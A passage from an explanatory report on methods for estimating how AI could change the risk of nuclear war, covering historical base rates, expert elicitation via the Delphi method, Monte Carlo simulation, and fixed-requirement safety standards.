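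The second-strike and preventive-war channels have no past cases to count, because no country has had good reason to think it could disarm a major nuclear rival, and no nuclear power has attacked another over AI.

Researchers have the best counts for false alarms, but AI in early warning is among the inputs that change the total least. Halving the uncertainty about how often an AI system misreads a sensor would barely reduce the uncertainty about the total.

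Inputs from history can also be weaker than they look. Hellman based his rate of events that might set off a superpower crisis on three cases. Baum and colleagues point out that with slightly different luck there could have been none or six, so he should have tried a range for this rate as well as for the later steps.

The model's baseline rate is one nuclear war every 400 years on average, and its rate with AI is one every 267 years. Nobody could tell these rates apart by counting wars within any useful period, so researchers have to rely on judgment for most of the total.

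### Asking experts about events nobody has seen

Touzet and colleagues recommend choosing experts with varied backgrounds, training them to give well-calibrated probabilities, and following a formal procedure such as the Delphi method. In that method, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. This makes it harder for a confident speaker to sway everyone else. It also addresses people's tendency to overestimate dangers they have recently heard a lot about, a bias that seems especially relevant to a war over AI.

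However, experts can agree and still be wrong, and no procedure can give them experience they lack. The National Academies advise telling decision makers how the experts were chosen and whether they represent the range of opinion. To keep experts within their fields, an analyst of preventive war could ask AI researchers how likely one country is to gain a large lead, China specialists how Chinese leaders would react, and military specialists whether the fighting would stay conventional. Each group would need to know what the earlier groups had assumed. Otherwise, the military specialists might imagine a limited cyberattack when the China specialists had imagined missile strikes.

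A study by Murray, described by Touzet and colleagues, offers a way to tie such judgments to something measurable. In it, cybersecurity experts saw progressively harder tasks that an AI model could complete, and estimated how likely attackers with access to such a model would be to succeed at one step of a cyberattack. Researchers could ask officers a similar question about early warning, such as how often they would pass on an alarm from a system with a given error rate, and compare the answers with what officers do in exercises. It is hard to think of a similar test for a leader's decision to start a preventive war. War games are the obvious candidate, but the National Academies caution that they don't directly give the probability of an outcome.

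Once the experts have answered, the analyst can run a Monte Carlo simulation, the method of repeated random draws that Barrett and colleagues used for false alarms. Touzet and colleagues warn that such a simulation is no better than the ranges it starts from. The extreme result of 0.645 will almost never appear if the analyst draws the three preventive-war factors separately, but it will appear often if the factors are linked so that they tend to be high together. Touzet and colleagues recommend showing decision makers several curves, because a single average would hide disagreement among experts. For this model, the analyst could show one curve for each baseline and each view of how the preventive-war factors are linked.

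Some industries do not rely on probabilities for their worst accidents. The US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight certifies a vessel only when engineers show with measurements and tests that it meets fixed requirements. The programme does not accept probability estimates, because nobody can verify them. Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees for the gravest risks from AI, though they concede that current AI systems are too poorly understood to provide them.

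Fixed requirements would suit some channels much better than others. A government could keep every AI system physically separate from the equipment that sends launch orders, and inspectors could check the wiring, but no inspection could show that a rival's leaders will never decide to attack that government's data centres.
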